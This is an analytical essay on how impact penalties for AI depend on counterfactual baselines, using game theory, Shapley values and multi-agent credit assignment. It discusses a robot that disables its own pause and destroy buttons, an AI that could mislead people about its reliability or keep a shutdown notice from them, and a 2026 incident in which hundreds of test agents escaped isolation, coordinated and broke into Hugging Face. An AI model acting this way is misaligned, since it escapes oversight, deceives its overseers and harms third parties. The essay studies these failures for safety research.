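Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes, she can reach any given outcome half the time. The squared chances add up to 4 × ¼ = 1, so her power is 0 bits. Squaring the chances rewards the robot for making outcomes reliable.

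The robot's reward at each moment depends on the sum of 2⁻ᵂ over all the people, which it tries to keep small, now and in the future. This protects people who have little power. If two people have 1 bit each, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. Taking away one person's last bit raises her term to 1, so the sum exceeds 1 however much the other person gains. The protection weakens with more people. With three people at 1 bit each, the robot could take one person's last bit and still lower the sum by raising each of the others above 2 bits.

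To estimate V(g), the robot needs a model of how people respond to it and to one another. Heitzig and Potham assume that each person has fixed beliefs about what other people will do, acts partly out of habit, and otherwise follows a quantal-response model. They also assume that each person expects the robot to take the worst action it hasn't publicly ruled out. They say they make this assumption to give the robot a reason to make commitments, "not for realism".

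Suppose a robot has two unlabelled buttons and secretly plans to bring tea for the left one and coffee for the right. A person who expects the worst sees no difference between the buttons and presses one at random. She gets the drink she wants half the time, so her power is log₂(2 × ¼) = −1 bit. If the robot labels the buttons and commits to following the labels, and she makes no mistakes, she always gets the right drink and has 1 bit of power. The robot responds to each button as before, but the commitment raises her power by 2 bits because it lets her plan.

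Modelling people's mistakes partly answers Collman's worry about relying on good planners. A robot that offers k options has to allow for people choosing the wrong one, and the best k is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably they choose and ζ is the exponent in the power formula, here 2. With β = 2, that is about six options. More options would give people less power, because they would make more mistakes.

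Heitzig and Potham tested the metric in a small grid where a locked door separates a person from the square she wants to reach. The robot doesn't know which square that is. In all five training runs it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way. The grid had only one person in it, so the experiment couldn't test the assumptions about how people respond to each other.

A follow-up, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), lets people adapt to what they have seen the robot do. Someone who has pressed the left button and got tea can press it again. But she still can't observe the robot's policy, so she doesn't respond to it. If the robot secretly plans to swap the drinks tomorrow, she will still press the left button. In terms of the four counterfactuals, people can re-optimise after the robot has acted but not in advance, unless the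 robot makes a commitment.

The follow-up also analyses a robot that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. A person has power y while the robot is active and less power, x, without it. Heitzig and Potham find that, for most settings, the robot disables the destroy button because destruction would make the loss permanent. It leaves the pause button working unless people are too likely to use the buttons or the gap y − x is too large. That gap depends on how the robot models everyone else. If the ferry AI assumes that the neighbour will never own a boat again, it overestimates what the islander would lose without the ferry. It then has more reason to disable the pause button than if it expected the neighbour to buy a boat.

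## What happens when people anticipate the AI's policy?

The islander's neighbour sold his motorboat because he expected the ferry to keep running. People plan around what they expect others to do, and those plans affect how much they lose if the others stop. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used driving to illustrate this in an exchange with Victoria Krakovna about which baseline best matches what people mean by "impact".

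Krakovna proposed the stepwise inaction baseline for measuring one agent's impact on another. Shah replied that on a road, this means comparing the actual traffic with a world where all the other drivers fall into a coma. Their cars crash and the wrecks jam the road, so by this measure everyone who keeps driving has a huge impact on you. Krakovna agreed that the stepwise version had problems, and suggested a baseline where the other drivers had never left their garages. Shah answered that the roads would then always be empty, so you would feel a constant impact from not being able to drive at 120 mph.

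Suppose a commute takes 30 minutes in normal traffic, three hours among wrecked cars, and 15 minutes on an empty road. The other drivers shorten the commute by 150 minutes if the baseline is the road with the wrecks, but lengthen it by 15 minutes if the baseline is the empty road.

Driverless taxis can also stop in the road or never set out. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display on 4 July 2026, and that some ran out of power and needed towing. If the company had kept them in the depot that night, other drivers would not have had stranded taxis in their way. Dadgostari and Nazemi treat fixing a player's action and removing the player as separate interventions.

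Shah suggested comparing what an agent does with what the affected person expected it to do. The commuter expected the others to drive normally, so their driving has roughly no impact on her. If one of them did fall unconscious and crash, the impact would be large. When a stranger steps on your foot, this baseline gives the same result as the stepwise one, because you didn't expect them to.

Krakovna objected that the expectation baseline is a counterfactual too, since somebody has to work out how the world would have unfolded if it had gone as expected. The baseline also requires a lot of subjective information that may be hard to get from people. Sometimes there may be no clear expectation, as when someone is surprised by a friend's behaviour but also feels that they should have seen it coming.

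Shah agreed that there was no clear way to turn the idea into code. He meant it as an account of what people call impactful, and had no strong opinion on which baseline would best prevent a catastrophe. As a penalty it would have an obvious flaw, because the AI would not be penalised for harm that everyone expects. If an AI polluted a river every Friday, its measured impact would fall to zero once the people downstream had come to expect it.

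### A backup that people can keep or drop

Suppose an AI runs a village's water supply, and a day's water is worth 1 to the villagers. They can keep an old hand pump in working order for 0.2 a day, whether or not they use it, and it supplies the same water. On any given day the AI runs with probability p, which everyone knows. On average the villagers get

with the pump: 1 − 0.2 = 0.8
without the pump: p

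They therefore keep the pump only if p is below 0.8.

The AI's impact is what the villagers get now minus what they would get if it idled. If it idles without warning (a post-policy intervention), they have a pump only if they had already decided to keep one. If they know in advance that it will idle (a pre-policy intervention), they keep the pump and get 0.8.

| AI runs on | Villagers keep the pump | Villagers get | Impact, surprise idling | Impact, announced idling |
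|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of days | No | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 90% of days | No | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 79% of days | Yes | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% of days | Yes | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Now give the AI a reward of r for each day it runs, and subtract w times its impact. Its daily total is

always runs, surprise baseline: r − w
always runs, announced baseline: r − 0.2w
runs on 79% of days, either baseline: 0.79r

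The AI gets a higher total by running on 79% of days than by running every day if w exceeds 0.21r under the surprise baseline, or 1.05r under the announced one. At w = 0.5r, the surprise baseline gives the reliable AI a total of 0.5r and the unreliable one 0.79r. An AI that chooses the higher total lowers its measured impact from 1 to 0 but leaves the villagers 0.2 a day worse off than a reliable AI would.

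The unreliable AI has some advantage, because a village that keeps its pump can cope with an unexpected breakdown. But the villagers might prefer to have an AI that always runs and buy that protection themselves for 0.2 a day.

The penalty here depends on the AI's whole policy. On a morning when both AIs run, they do the same thing, but the reliable one has an impact of 1 and the other has none, because of how often each runs on other mornings. An AI that chose each day's action separately, taking the pump's condition as given, would have no reason to make itself unreliable to change the villagers' plans. If there were no pump, it would compare r − w for running with 0 for idling, and would run as long as w was below r. If w were above r, it would idle and leave the village without water.

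### Reliance makes stopping costly

If the AI is switched off without warning after the villagers have scrapped the pump, they lose 1 a day until they replace it. With enough notice, they lose 0.2. An operator who expects to retire the system can therefore avoid most of the harm by telling people early. In an emergency there is no time for that, so when people rely on the AI, the most urgent shutdowns do the most harm.

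People can also lose a backup without deciding to. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. The study compared procedures done without the AI in the three months before and after its introduction. Nineteen experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after.

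If the AI caused that drop, its measured benefit would be 6 percentage points larger compared with switching it off now than with never having introduced it. The study wasn't randomised, so the drop may have other causes, such as the mix of patients or the season. The review found no other direct evidence on whether doctors lose skill this way.

The choice of baseline also affects whether the AI has a reason to resist shutdown. An inaction baseline doesn't penalise the AI for stopping, however many people depend on it. Under Shah's expectation baseline, an AI that people rely on has no impact while it runs and an impact of 1 when it stops, so penalising this impact would give the AI a reason to keep running.

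The operator could remove that reason by announcing that the AI will stop on Friday. People would then expect it to stop, and running on Saturday would count as the impact. But an AI that wanted to continue would gain from making sure nobody heard the announcement. Carey and Everitt's condition of caution addresses the problem more directly. It requires that people can shut an AI down without falling below a neutral level, which in the village would mean keeping the pump.

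### People who know about the penalty

Suppose w is 2r, and the AI can see the pump and chooses each day's action separately. If there is no pump, running has an impact of 1 and earns the AI r − 2r = −r, so it idles. If there is a pump, running has no impact and earns the AI r, so it runs. The AI therefore supplies water only when the villagers don't need it. Villagers who understand the penalty will keep the pump and get 0.8 a day, as they would have without the AI.

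Other people can use the penalty to steer the AI. A rival water company that wants the AI out of the village could pay the villagers to scrap their pump. Unlike the contractor's empty threat to walk out, scrapping the pump would still affect the baseline if we required subgame perfection, because the pump would really be gone.

The AI could also gain from seeming unreliable. If it ran every day while the villagers believed it ran on only 79% of days, they would keep the pump, and it would earn the full r with no penalty. A penalty meant to keep the AI harmless would then reward it for misleading people about its reliability.

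A designer who wants to detect this needs to know both the probability that the AI runs and the probability people assign to it running. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) makes this kind of distinction in a general model of designing rules for AI agents. Each agent plans according to its own beliefs, the designer judges outcomes by its own probability model, and their starting assumptions can differ.

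### Committing to a policy

The AI that runs on 79% of days has to stick to that policy. Once the villagers have decided to keep the pump, the AI could run every day with no impact and earn more. But if they expect it to, they will scrap the pump.

Suppose w is still 2r, and neither side can see what the other has chosen for the day. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random. The AI runs on 80% of days, which leaves the villagers indifferent about having the pump ready, and they have it ready on half of days, which leaves the AI indifferent about running. The AI's penalties cancel its rewards, so its total is 0. If it publicly committed to running on 79% of days, its total would rise to 0.79r, and the villagers would still get 0.8.

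Mishra and colleagues use a small game to show how commitment works. The leader chooses T or B, and the follower chooses L or R. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays T | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

In this game, the leader chooses T or B and the follower chooses L or R. T is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The follower knows this and plays L, so the leader gets 2. If the leader publicly commits to B, the follower does better with R, and the leader gets 3. The commitment has to be binding, because once the follower has chosen R, the leader would rather switch to T and get 4.

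The commitment also has to be public. If the leader commits to B in secret, the follower still plays L. Mishra and colleagues' text gives the leader's payoff in that case as 2, but their table gives it as 1. A secret commitment therefore leaves the leader worse off than no commitment.

The leader can do better still by committing to play T two-thirds of the time and B the rest. The follower is then indifferent between L and R, and if she chooses R, the leader averages about 3.67. If the leader played T any more often, the follower would switch to L. Similarly, the AI in the village does best by committing to run as often as it can without leading the villagers to drop the pump.

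We can also use this table to measure impact if the leader is an AI and B means idling. The AI normally plays T, and the follower gets 1. If the AI idles without warning, she gets 0, so its normal policy benefits her by 1. If it announces that it will idle, she gets 2, so its normal policy harms her by 1. A penalty that counts only the size of the change would be the same in both cases.

Sometimes the leader has no reason to break the commitment. *Attaining Human's Desirable Outcomes in Human-AI Interaction via Structural Causal Games* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a household robot that can cook or help a person take out the trash, while the person can join in or hire outside help. If the robot cooks and the person hires help, each gets a payoff of 1. If they take out the trash together, each gets 2. Both arrangements are equilibria, so the pair can get stuck in the worse one.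 Fixing the robot's policy to "help with the trash" before the person chooses moves them to the better one, where neither would gain by switching alone.

If the robot then goes back to cooking, the person's loss depends on whether the robot gave warning. Without warning, the person tries to do the job alone, fails and gets 0, a loss of 2, whereas a person who is warned hires help and loses only 1.

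### Predicting people who are predicting the AI

To calculate a baseline, a designer has to predict what people would have if the AI idled. That prediction affects the penalty, which affects the AI's policy, which affects what people prepare for. Their preparations can then change what they would have if the AI idled.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions of this kind, which they call performative. In their example, a bank judges that a customer may fail to repay a loan and charges a high interest rate, which makes the customer more likely to fail. They write D(θ) for the cases that arise when people act on a model with settings θ, and ℓ(z; θ) for that model's error on a case z. They then distinguish a stable model from an optimal one:

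stable: θ* minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases from D(θ*)
optimal: θ* minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases from D(θ)

A stable model is the best one for the cases it has brought about, so retraining it gives the same model. An optimal model has the lowest error when each model is judged on the cases that its own use would produce. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) makes the same distinction for predictions made one after another. The distinction resembles the one between external regret, which compares alternatives on the same data, and policy regret, which evaluates each alternative on the data that would have resulted from using it.

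Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose odds depend partly on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, a forecast of 0.5 + θ makes the true chance of heads 0.7 + 0.2θ. Half of the coins are mirror images, with tails in place of heads. If we start with a forecast of 70% and keep correcting it to match the results, it moves to 74%, then 74.8%, and settles at 75%. That forecast is stable, and accurate because the true chance is then also 75%.

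The optimal forecast is about 83%, although the true chance is then only about 77%. Its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable forecast, because a more extreme forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. A designer who wants to know what people would do should avoid rewarding a predictor for lowering its error by making people more predictable.

The water AI faces a similar choice between policies. At w = 0.5r, running every day is stable if the AI takes the villagers' arrangements as given, because once they have scrapped the pump, running still earns the AI 0.5r, which is more than it would get by idling. An AI that also counts how the villagers will respond runs on 79% of days and gets 0.79r. That policy is optimal for the AI, but the villagers get 0.8 instead of 1.

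At w = 2r, retraining may never settle. Suppose the designer measures the cost of idling each month and retrains the AI, while the villagers plan according to what the AI did last month. The pattern is then:

1. The villagers have a pump, so idling would cost them nothing. The AI runs every day, and they get 0.8.
2. Having seen it run, they scrap the pump. Idling would now cost them 1, so the retrained AI idles, and they get 0.
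3. They restore the pump, and the pattern begins again.

They average 0.4 a day, half of what they would get with the pump and no AI.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the error function is smooth and curved enough, and if the data don't respond too strongly to changes in the model. Without these conditions, it can fail to converge. In the village, a tiny change in p around 0.8 leads everyone to keep or scrap the pump at once. If each household had its own pump with a different running cost, households would give up their pumps at different levels of p, so the response would be more gradual.

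AI agents that learn to predict one another can have the same problem. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) analyses agents whose predictions shape their policies, which then produce the data for the next predictions. It finds that an equilibrium with randomisation exists under standard assumptions, but one without randomisation may not. The village at w = 2r is a simple example, since its only equilibrium involves randomisation.

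Perdomo and colleagues describe only worlds in which some model is in use. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that their framework therefore can't define the effect of deploying a system compared with leaving it off. The paper adds the case in which the system is off, and shows that a predictor of what would happen in that case can be stable under retraining even though it doesn't minimise error while the system is on.

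This is close to what an inaction baseline needs, but the designer must be careful about the source of the data. Records from before the AI arrived, when the village had a working pump, give a value of 0.8. That value is right if the AI announces that it will idle, but the villagers would get 0 if it idled without warning.

If the AI never idles, there will be no data on what happens when it idles unexpectedly, so a badly wrong baseline could go uncorrected indefinitely. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a similar case, a stable predictor, whose optimality can't be refuted using the data it induces.

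The designer could instead act as a Stackelberg leader and work out in advance how people would respond to each possible baseline. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) studies a similar problem, in which a leader publishes a predictor and a follower reacts by changing some of the quantities it depends on. Such problems are hard to solve in general. The reaction can also push those quantities outside the range of the training data, where a learned predictor needs extra assumptions. A long shutdown of an AI that has never stopped before would probably also create conditions outside that range.

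When there are several predictors, each one's data also depend on the others. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of banks that each build a model to predict who will repay a loan, where each model affects who applies to every bank. It distinguishes a Nash equilibrium, in which no bank could do better by changing its model, from a stable equilibrium, in which each model only has to be the best for the current applicants.

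### Who knows about the announcement?

An announcement helps people prepare only if they find it credible enough. Suppose the water AI has always run, and its operator now announces that it will idle tomorrow. A villager without a pump loses 1 if the AI idles, so if she gives this a probability of c, her expected loss is c. If keeping a pump ready costs 0.2, she prepares when c is above 0.2, so even a doubtful warning can be enough. If the pump cost 0.9, she would have to be more than 90% sure. If an operator keeps announcing shutdowns and then cancelling them, a real one may have the full effect of a surprise.

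When a backup takes several people, each of them also needs to know what the others have heard. Take the two farmers from earlier, here called Ann and Ben, who can nearly replace the AI's grain drying if they both pay for a dryer. Suppose the operator tells each of them privately that the AI will idle. Ann may think Ben still expects the AI to dry his grain and so won't pay. If Ben thinks the same about her, neither pays, and the AI's measured impact is 70 percentage points even though both had notice. If the operator tells them together, they can agree to buy the dryer, which would reduce the impact to 10 points.

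Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, give a precise notation for such differences. They write ab if agent a knows b's strategy, and abc if a knows that b knows c's strategy. After the private letters, Ann and Ben both know the AI's strategy, but Ann doesn't know that Ben knows it, so the entry Ann–Ben–AI is missing. A strategy is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Sierra Miranda and Studer prove that agents need common knowledge of strategies to solve a standard consensus problem, in which they all have to settle on the same answer. They note that most earlier work assumed either that agents know nothing about each other's strategies or that all strategies are common knowledge, and the surprise and announced baselines are similarly extreme.

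People can also be wrong about what others believe. Foxabbott and colleagues give a numerical example of an AI that mistakes an honesty test for a test of dangerous capabilities. The AI has high capabilities with probability 0.1, and gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 otherwise. The human gets 1 for deploying an honest AI, −5 for deploying a dishonest one, and 0 for not deploying. The AI always reports low capabilities, and the human rejects it when the report is false, so the AI averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the human averages 0.9. If the AI had understood the test, it would have been honest and both would have got 1.

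Nash equilibrium is a poor guide here because it lets the AI expect the human to act in ways that make no sense given what the AI thinks the human believes. Foxabbott and colleagues' limited-depth method avoids this. At its deepest level, an agent treats everyone else's policy as fixed, as the fixed-policy counterfactual does. Each further level lets people adapt to what they think others will do.

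An AI that calculates its own penalty could make a similar mistake. Suppose the water AI believes that the villagers have read a notice about tomorrow's shutdown, but none of them has seen it. The AI would calculate a penalty of 0.2 for idling when the correct penalty is 1. Better predictions of what informed villagers would do can't fix this error, because the AI is wrong about whether they are informed.

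Experiments could help show what people believe in such situations. *The Morality Game* (2026) describes an online platform for studying cooperation that represents players' beliefs, true or false, about payoffs, what others will do and what others believe. Its artificial players act on their beliefs, not on the true state of the game. A designer could use a similar set-up to see how many people keep a backup after a public announcement, a private one or none.

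## How is an effect divided when several agents, or copies of one AI, cause it?

A designer who knows exactly what every other agent would do can still miscount an effect that several agents cause together. Suppose three AIs run factories on a lake, and waste from any one factory is enough to kill the fish, which counts as a harm of 1. All three discharge waste on the same day. If one AI had idled while the other two discharged waste, the fish would still have died, so that AI's impact is 0. The same is true of the other two, so the three impacts add up to 0 even though the total harm is 1.

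Suppose two AIs each release a chemical, and the chemicals are harmless separately but kill fish when mixed. If either AI had idled, the fish would have lived, so each AI has an impact of 1. Their impacts add up to 2, although the total harm is only 1.

*Shapley values* (2019) defines this with-and-without measure as the value of the world with an agent minus its value without that agent, and argues that it fails when several actors are involved. Holding the others to what they actually did removes the timber company's excuse that a rival would have felled the wood anyway, because the rival had done nothing. It doesn't help at the lake, where the other factories did discharge their waste.

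### Averaging over orders of arrival

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides a total among the agents who produced it. We imagine the agents joining one at a time, assign each agent the change in the total when it joins, and average each agent's changes over every possible order.

At the lake, the first factory to arrive kills the fish and the other two change nothing. Each factory is first in two of the six possible orders, so each gets 1/3. With the chemicals, the harm occurs when the second AI arrives. Each AI is second in one of the two possible orders, so each gets 1/2. Both sets of values now add up to 1.

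In general, let v(C) be the harm when only the agents in group C act, and let n be the number of agents. Then

Shapley value of i = Σ over C of [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C and i) − v(C) ]

The sum covers every group C that leaves out agent i, and the weight is the share of orders in which exactly the agents in C arrive before i. Garrido-Merchán lists four conditions that only this rule satisfies: the values add up to the total, interchangeable agents get equal values, an agent that never changes the result gets 0, and an agent's value for two tasks together is the sum of its values for each.

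The division affects what a penalty encourages. Suppose each factory AI gains 0.3 by discharging its waste, and the penalty has a weight of 1. Under the with-and-without measure, once two factories discharge, the third can do so without penalty. All three discharging is therefore an equilibrium, although they gain 0.9 in total and do harm of 1. Under the Shapley division, an AI that discharges alongside both others receives a penalty of 1/3, which exceeds its gain. The penalty is larger when fewer others discharge, so all three idle.

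But the Shapley value can be a poor guide for a single decision. Suppose one of the two chemical plants will release its chemical whatever happens, and the AI at the other would gain 0.7 by releasing its own. The Shapley penalty of 1/2 wouldn't stop the AI, even though idling would prevent the whole harm, but the with-and-without penalty of 1 would. A designer who mainly wants restraint could use whichever penalty is larger, and accept that the penalties may add up to more than the harm.

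Using the Shapley value still requires deciding how other people respond, because someone has to specify v(C), the value that each coalition C would produce by itself. In the snowplough example, the AI clears the whole road whether or not the neighbour is there, but how much she would clear alone depends on whether we hold her behaviour fixed or let her respond to the AI's absence.

| Counterfactual | Neighbour alone clears | AI's with-and-without impact | AI's Shapley value | Neighbour's Shapley value |
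|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed actions | 0% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Fixed policies | 40% | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Re-optimising after the fact | 70% | 30 | 65 | 35 |
| Re-optimising in advance | 90% | 10 | 55 | 45 |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is half as wide for the Shapley value as for the with-and-without impact. But the Shapley value also gives the neighbour up to 45 points of credit for a road she never touched.

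### The IMPACT proposal

Turner guessed in the 2018 post on clinginess that a sound impact measure might need something like the Shapley value. A later forum post, *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT*, arrives near the same idea from another direction. Its author, midco, developed it while working on POWER. For a player's action, the definition comes to

IMPACT = expected outcome given the action and what the player knew − expected outcome given only what the player knew

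The IMPACT calculation holds the other players' strategies fixed and averages over the actions those strategies might produce. In one of midco's games, everyone flips a fair coin and the group wins if the number of heads is odd. Learning how one coin landed leaves the chance of winning at 1/2, so every player's IMPACT is 0. The with-and-without measure gives the opposite answer, because turning over any single coin afterwards would change the result.

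midco proves that the variances of the separate IMPACTs can't add up to more than the variance of the outcome. This rules out one kind of double counting, but the total can still fall short, as it does with the coins. In the comments, midco credits Turner with pointing out the connection to Shapley values and suspects that the two are analogous, without being sure that the theorem carries over.

Suppose that players act independently, and that anyone who hasn't yet arrived draws their action at random from their strategy. IMPACT is then the change a player makes by arriving first, and the with-and-without measure is the change they make by arriving last. The Shapley value averages the change over every position from first to last.

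### Holding teammates still

Engineers who train teams of AIs have to divide credit too, because the whole team often receives a single reward. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, describe an established answer called the difference reward. It compares the team's reward with what the team would have received if one agent had taken a default action c:

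difference reward = r(s, u) − r(s, (u₋ₐ, c))

Here u is everyone's actions and u₋ₐ is everyone's except agent a's. Since the subtracted term doesn't depend on what agent a did, any action that raises the agent's difference reward also raises the team's reward. But the method needs a simulator or a learned reward model, and the right default action is often unclear.

Foerster and colleagues avoid choosing a default by averaging over the agent's own policy π:

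credit = Q(s, u) − Σ over u′ of π(u′) · Q(s, (u₋ₐ, u′))

Q is the reward the team can expect over the rest of the task. In the comparison, teammates therefore take the same current actions and follow their usual policies afterwards. Foerster and colleagues tested the method on teams of units in the video game StarCraft, where it performed significantly better on average than other methods of the same family.

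An impact penalty would work badly if its baseline averaged over the agent's own policy. Suppose two robots earn 1 by lifting a beam together. If both lift and the default is idling, each has a difference reward of 1. If the baseline is instead averaged over a robot's own policy, a robot that lifts 80% of the time has a baseline of 0.8 and gets 0.2 credit for lifting, while one that always lifts gets 0. That is sensible for training, since the robot that always lifts has nothing left to learn, but an AI that always did the same damage, such as polluting the river every Friday, would incur no penalty for it. According to *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026), the baseline measures an agent's contribution accurately assuming the agent has tried every action often enough in that situation. An AI that never idles doesn't meet this condition.

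Recent methods differ in what they hold fixed. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averages over how teammates behave under their current policies instead of fixing the actions they took. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) starts from the Shapley value but, because calculating it exactly would take too much computation, in practice masks one agent and preserves the others. This is again a difference reward, and it would give all three factories a value of 0.

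Difference rewards are attractive because they take little computation. Each agent needs one extra comparison, while an exact Shapley value for one of ten agents needs 512. Difference rewards can also train better. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) found that they identified decisive moments more sharply than an approximate Shapley value, and recommends them by default, keeping Shapley for cases where fairness matters most. However, difference rewards may not add up to the total the agents produce. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, three agents produce 14 together, but their difference rewards are 6, 6 and 3, which sum to 15. Their Shapley values are about 5.67, 5.67 and 2.67, which sum to 14 before rounding.

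### Letting the others reassign the item

Auction theory has a measure that compares outcomes for the other bidders with and without one bidder, and lets them adjust. Suppose three people bid 10, 7 and 4 for a painting, and the highest bidder wins. If we remove the winner and freeze the allocation, nobody gets the painting, so the winner's presence cost the other two nothing. If the auctioneer can reassign the painting, it goes to the second bidder, who values it at 7, so the winner's presence cost the other two 7.

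The Clarke payment charges each bidder this second amount. If f is the outcome the auctioneer chooses and vⱼ(b) is what bidder j says outcome b is worth, then

payment of i = max over b of Σ vⱼ(b) − Σ vⱼ(f), summing over everyone except i

This makes honesty the best policy for bidder i. Bidder i's net gain, which is what i gets out of f minus the payment, equals the value of f to everybody, including i, minus the most that the others could have had without i. Nothing i says can change what the others could have had without i. The auctioneer chooses f to maximise its total value according to the bids, so if i bids honestly, the auctioneer maximises i's net gain.

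In the auction, the winner pays 7 and is 3 better off, and any other winning bid would have given the same result. If the person who values the painting at 4 bid 11, they would win, pay 10 and be 6 worse off. With a frozen allocation the winner would pay nothing, so the person who values the painting at 4 would gain by bidding high enough to win.

Garrido-Merchán calls the Clarke payment and the difference reward "the same formula serving two purposes". In both, an agent can't influence the term it is compared with. But the difference reward holds everyone else's actions fixed, whereas the Clarke payment lets the auctioneer reallocate, which changes the answer in the painting example from 0 to 7. The other bidders keep their bids and only the allocation changes, as in the Chilean school admissions.

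Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2024), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, propose payments of this kind to charge AI agents for the harm they do to others. One lesson is easy to apply to impact penalties. If an AI occupies something scarce, such as a machine or a hospital bed, the comparison should let somebody else use it, because otherwise the AI appears to have taken nothing from anyone.

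The guarantee of honesty is more fragile. It holds when the bidder pays exactly the harm, but an impact penalty multiplies the harm by a weight. Suppose the highest rival bid is 7. With a weight of 2, a winner who values the painting at 10 would pay 14, and would do better to bid 6 and lose. With a weight of 1/2, someone who values it at 5 could bid 8, win, and pay 3.5, and so would gain by exaggerating.

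The calculation also assumes that, without the AI, the others would get the best outcome available to them as a group. This can be wrong, as it is for the two fishers who share a patrolled lake. With the patrol, they earn 6 between them. Without it, the most they could earn is also 6, by keeping to the quota, so the Clarke payment is 0. But they would actually overfish and earn 2. The patrol therefore gains them 4, which the Clarke payment can't reflect because it is never negative.

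Even in an auction, the guarantee of honest bids depends on an exact calculation. *Diffusion-Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (2026) applies the idea to advertisers who share one AI-generated image. For each advertiser, the auction generates the image again without them and charges them for what the others lost by their inclusion. Because it samples images instead of finding the best one, the payments lose this guarantee, though they worked reasonably well in experiments. A penalty that relied on a learned model of how people would reorganise would have the same weakness.

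Several bidders can also escape payment together. In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, one bidder wants only item A, worth 6 to them, another wants only item B, worth 5, and a third wants both or nothing and values the pair at 9. The first two win and pay 4 and 3. Suppose these two are copies of one AI, and each bids 9. If we remove either copy, the other's bid still matches the third bidder's, so each copy pays 0. If only one copy had exaggerated, its own payment would not have fallen. If the auctioneer had treated the copies as one bidder, they would have paid 9 in total.

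### One policy, many copies

Copies of an AI don't fit any of the four counterfactuals. When a designer changes the AI's policy, every copy changes with it, so the other copies neither stay fixed nor re-optimise.

Suppose a chatbot agrees to a harmful request half the time, and a user will try up to five separate conversations, each with a different copy. The user gets help with a probability of 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. If the first copy refuses and the others follow their usual policy, the probability is still about 94%, because the user can turn to another copy. The first copy's impact is therefore 3 percentage points. If the policy is changed so that every copy refuses, the user gets no help, and the impact of the change is 97 percentage points.

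Foerster and colleagues' StarCraft units are copies too, since they all share one network. Varying one unit's action while the rest stay still describes a change that training can't make. For small adjustments this does no damage. If the lake's three factories run the same AI and each copy discharges with probability p,

chance that the fish die = 1 − (1 − p)³
slope = 3(1 − p)²

Each copy considered separately contributes (1 − p)² to the slope, and the three contributions add up exactly to the total. But when p is 1, the slope is 0, so a training method that makes small adjustments would get no signal to reduce the discharge, even though a policy of idling would save the fish.

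An incident in July 2026 involved many more copies. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that were meant to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 95% were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

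The attack might still have happened if one agent had idled, since at least one did stay out after recognising the activity as malicious and the attack went ahead. Even the agent that set up the main message board may not have been essential, because others were already using a different one. Some agents probably mattered more than others. Participation rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% after one of them showed that a way in worked, but we don't know how soon another would have found it.

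On 12 July a large fraction of the agents stopped at once, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine. This was the closest the attack came to all of the agents idling. All eleven of the agents identified as its main coordinators were gone by early that day. Activity fell sharply before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, though a lack of useful results also contributed to the fall. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached some milestones that a lone agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, so the attack seems to have needed many agents, though few individual agents seem to have been essential.

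As a simplified model, suppose the 700 agents were interchangeable, any 100 of them could have carried out the attack, and the attack's harm is 1. If one agent idles, the other 699 can still carry out the attack, so that agent's impact is 0. Each agent's Shapley value is 1/700, which is easy to compute here because the harm depends only on how many agents take part. If the research model's policy is to idle, about 665 agents drop out together. The remaining 35 or so are too few for the attack, so the policy's impact is 1.

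A penalty on each agent's own reward might not have worked even if the penalties added up to the right total. Some agents accepted a high risk of failing their own task to gather information for the others, and coordinators recruited agents that had little of their budget left. A penalty would do little to deter an agent that has already given up on its own score. If every copy were penalised for the whole attack, the agent that stayed out would receive the same penalty as those that took part, so training could not favour staying out.

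The right comparison therefore depends on what the operator is deciding. Stopping one run makes one agent idle. Withdrawing the research model makes all of its copies idle, while the GPT-5.6 Sol agents follow their usual policy on a much quieter message board. A change in how OpenAI trains its models might alter both groups, but it wouldn't alter other companies' agents, which according to Wijk and colleagues have also improvised such message boards.
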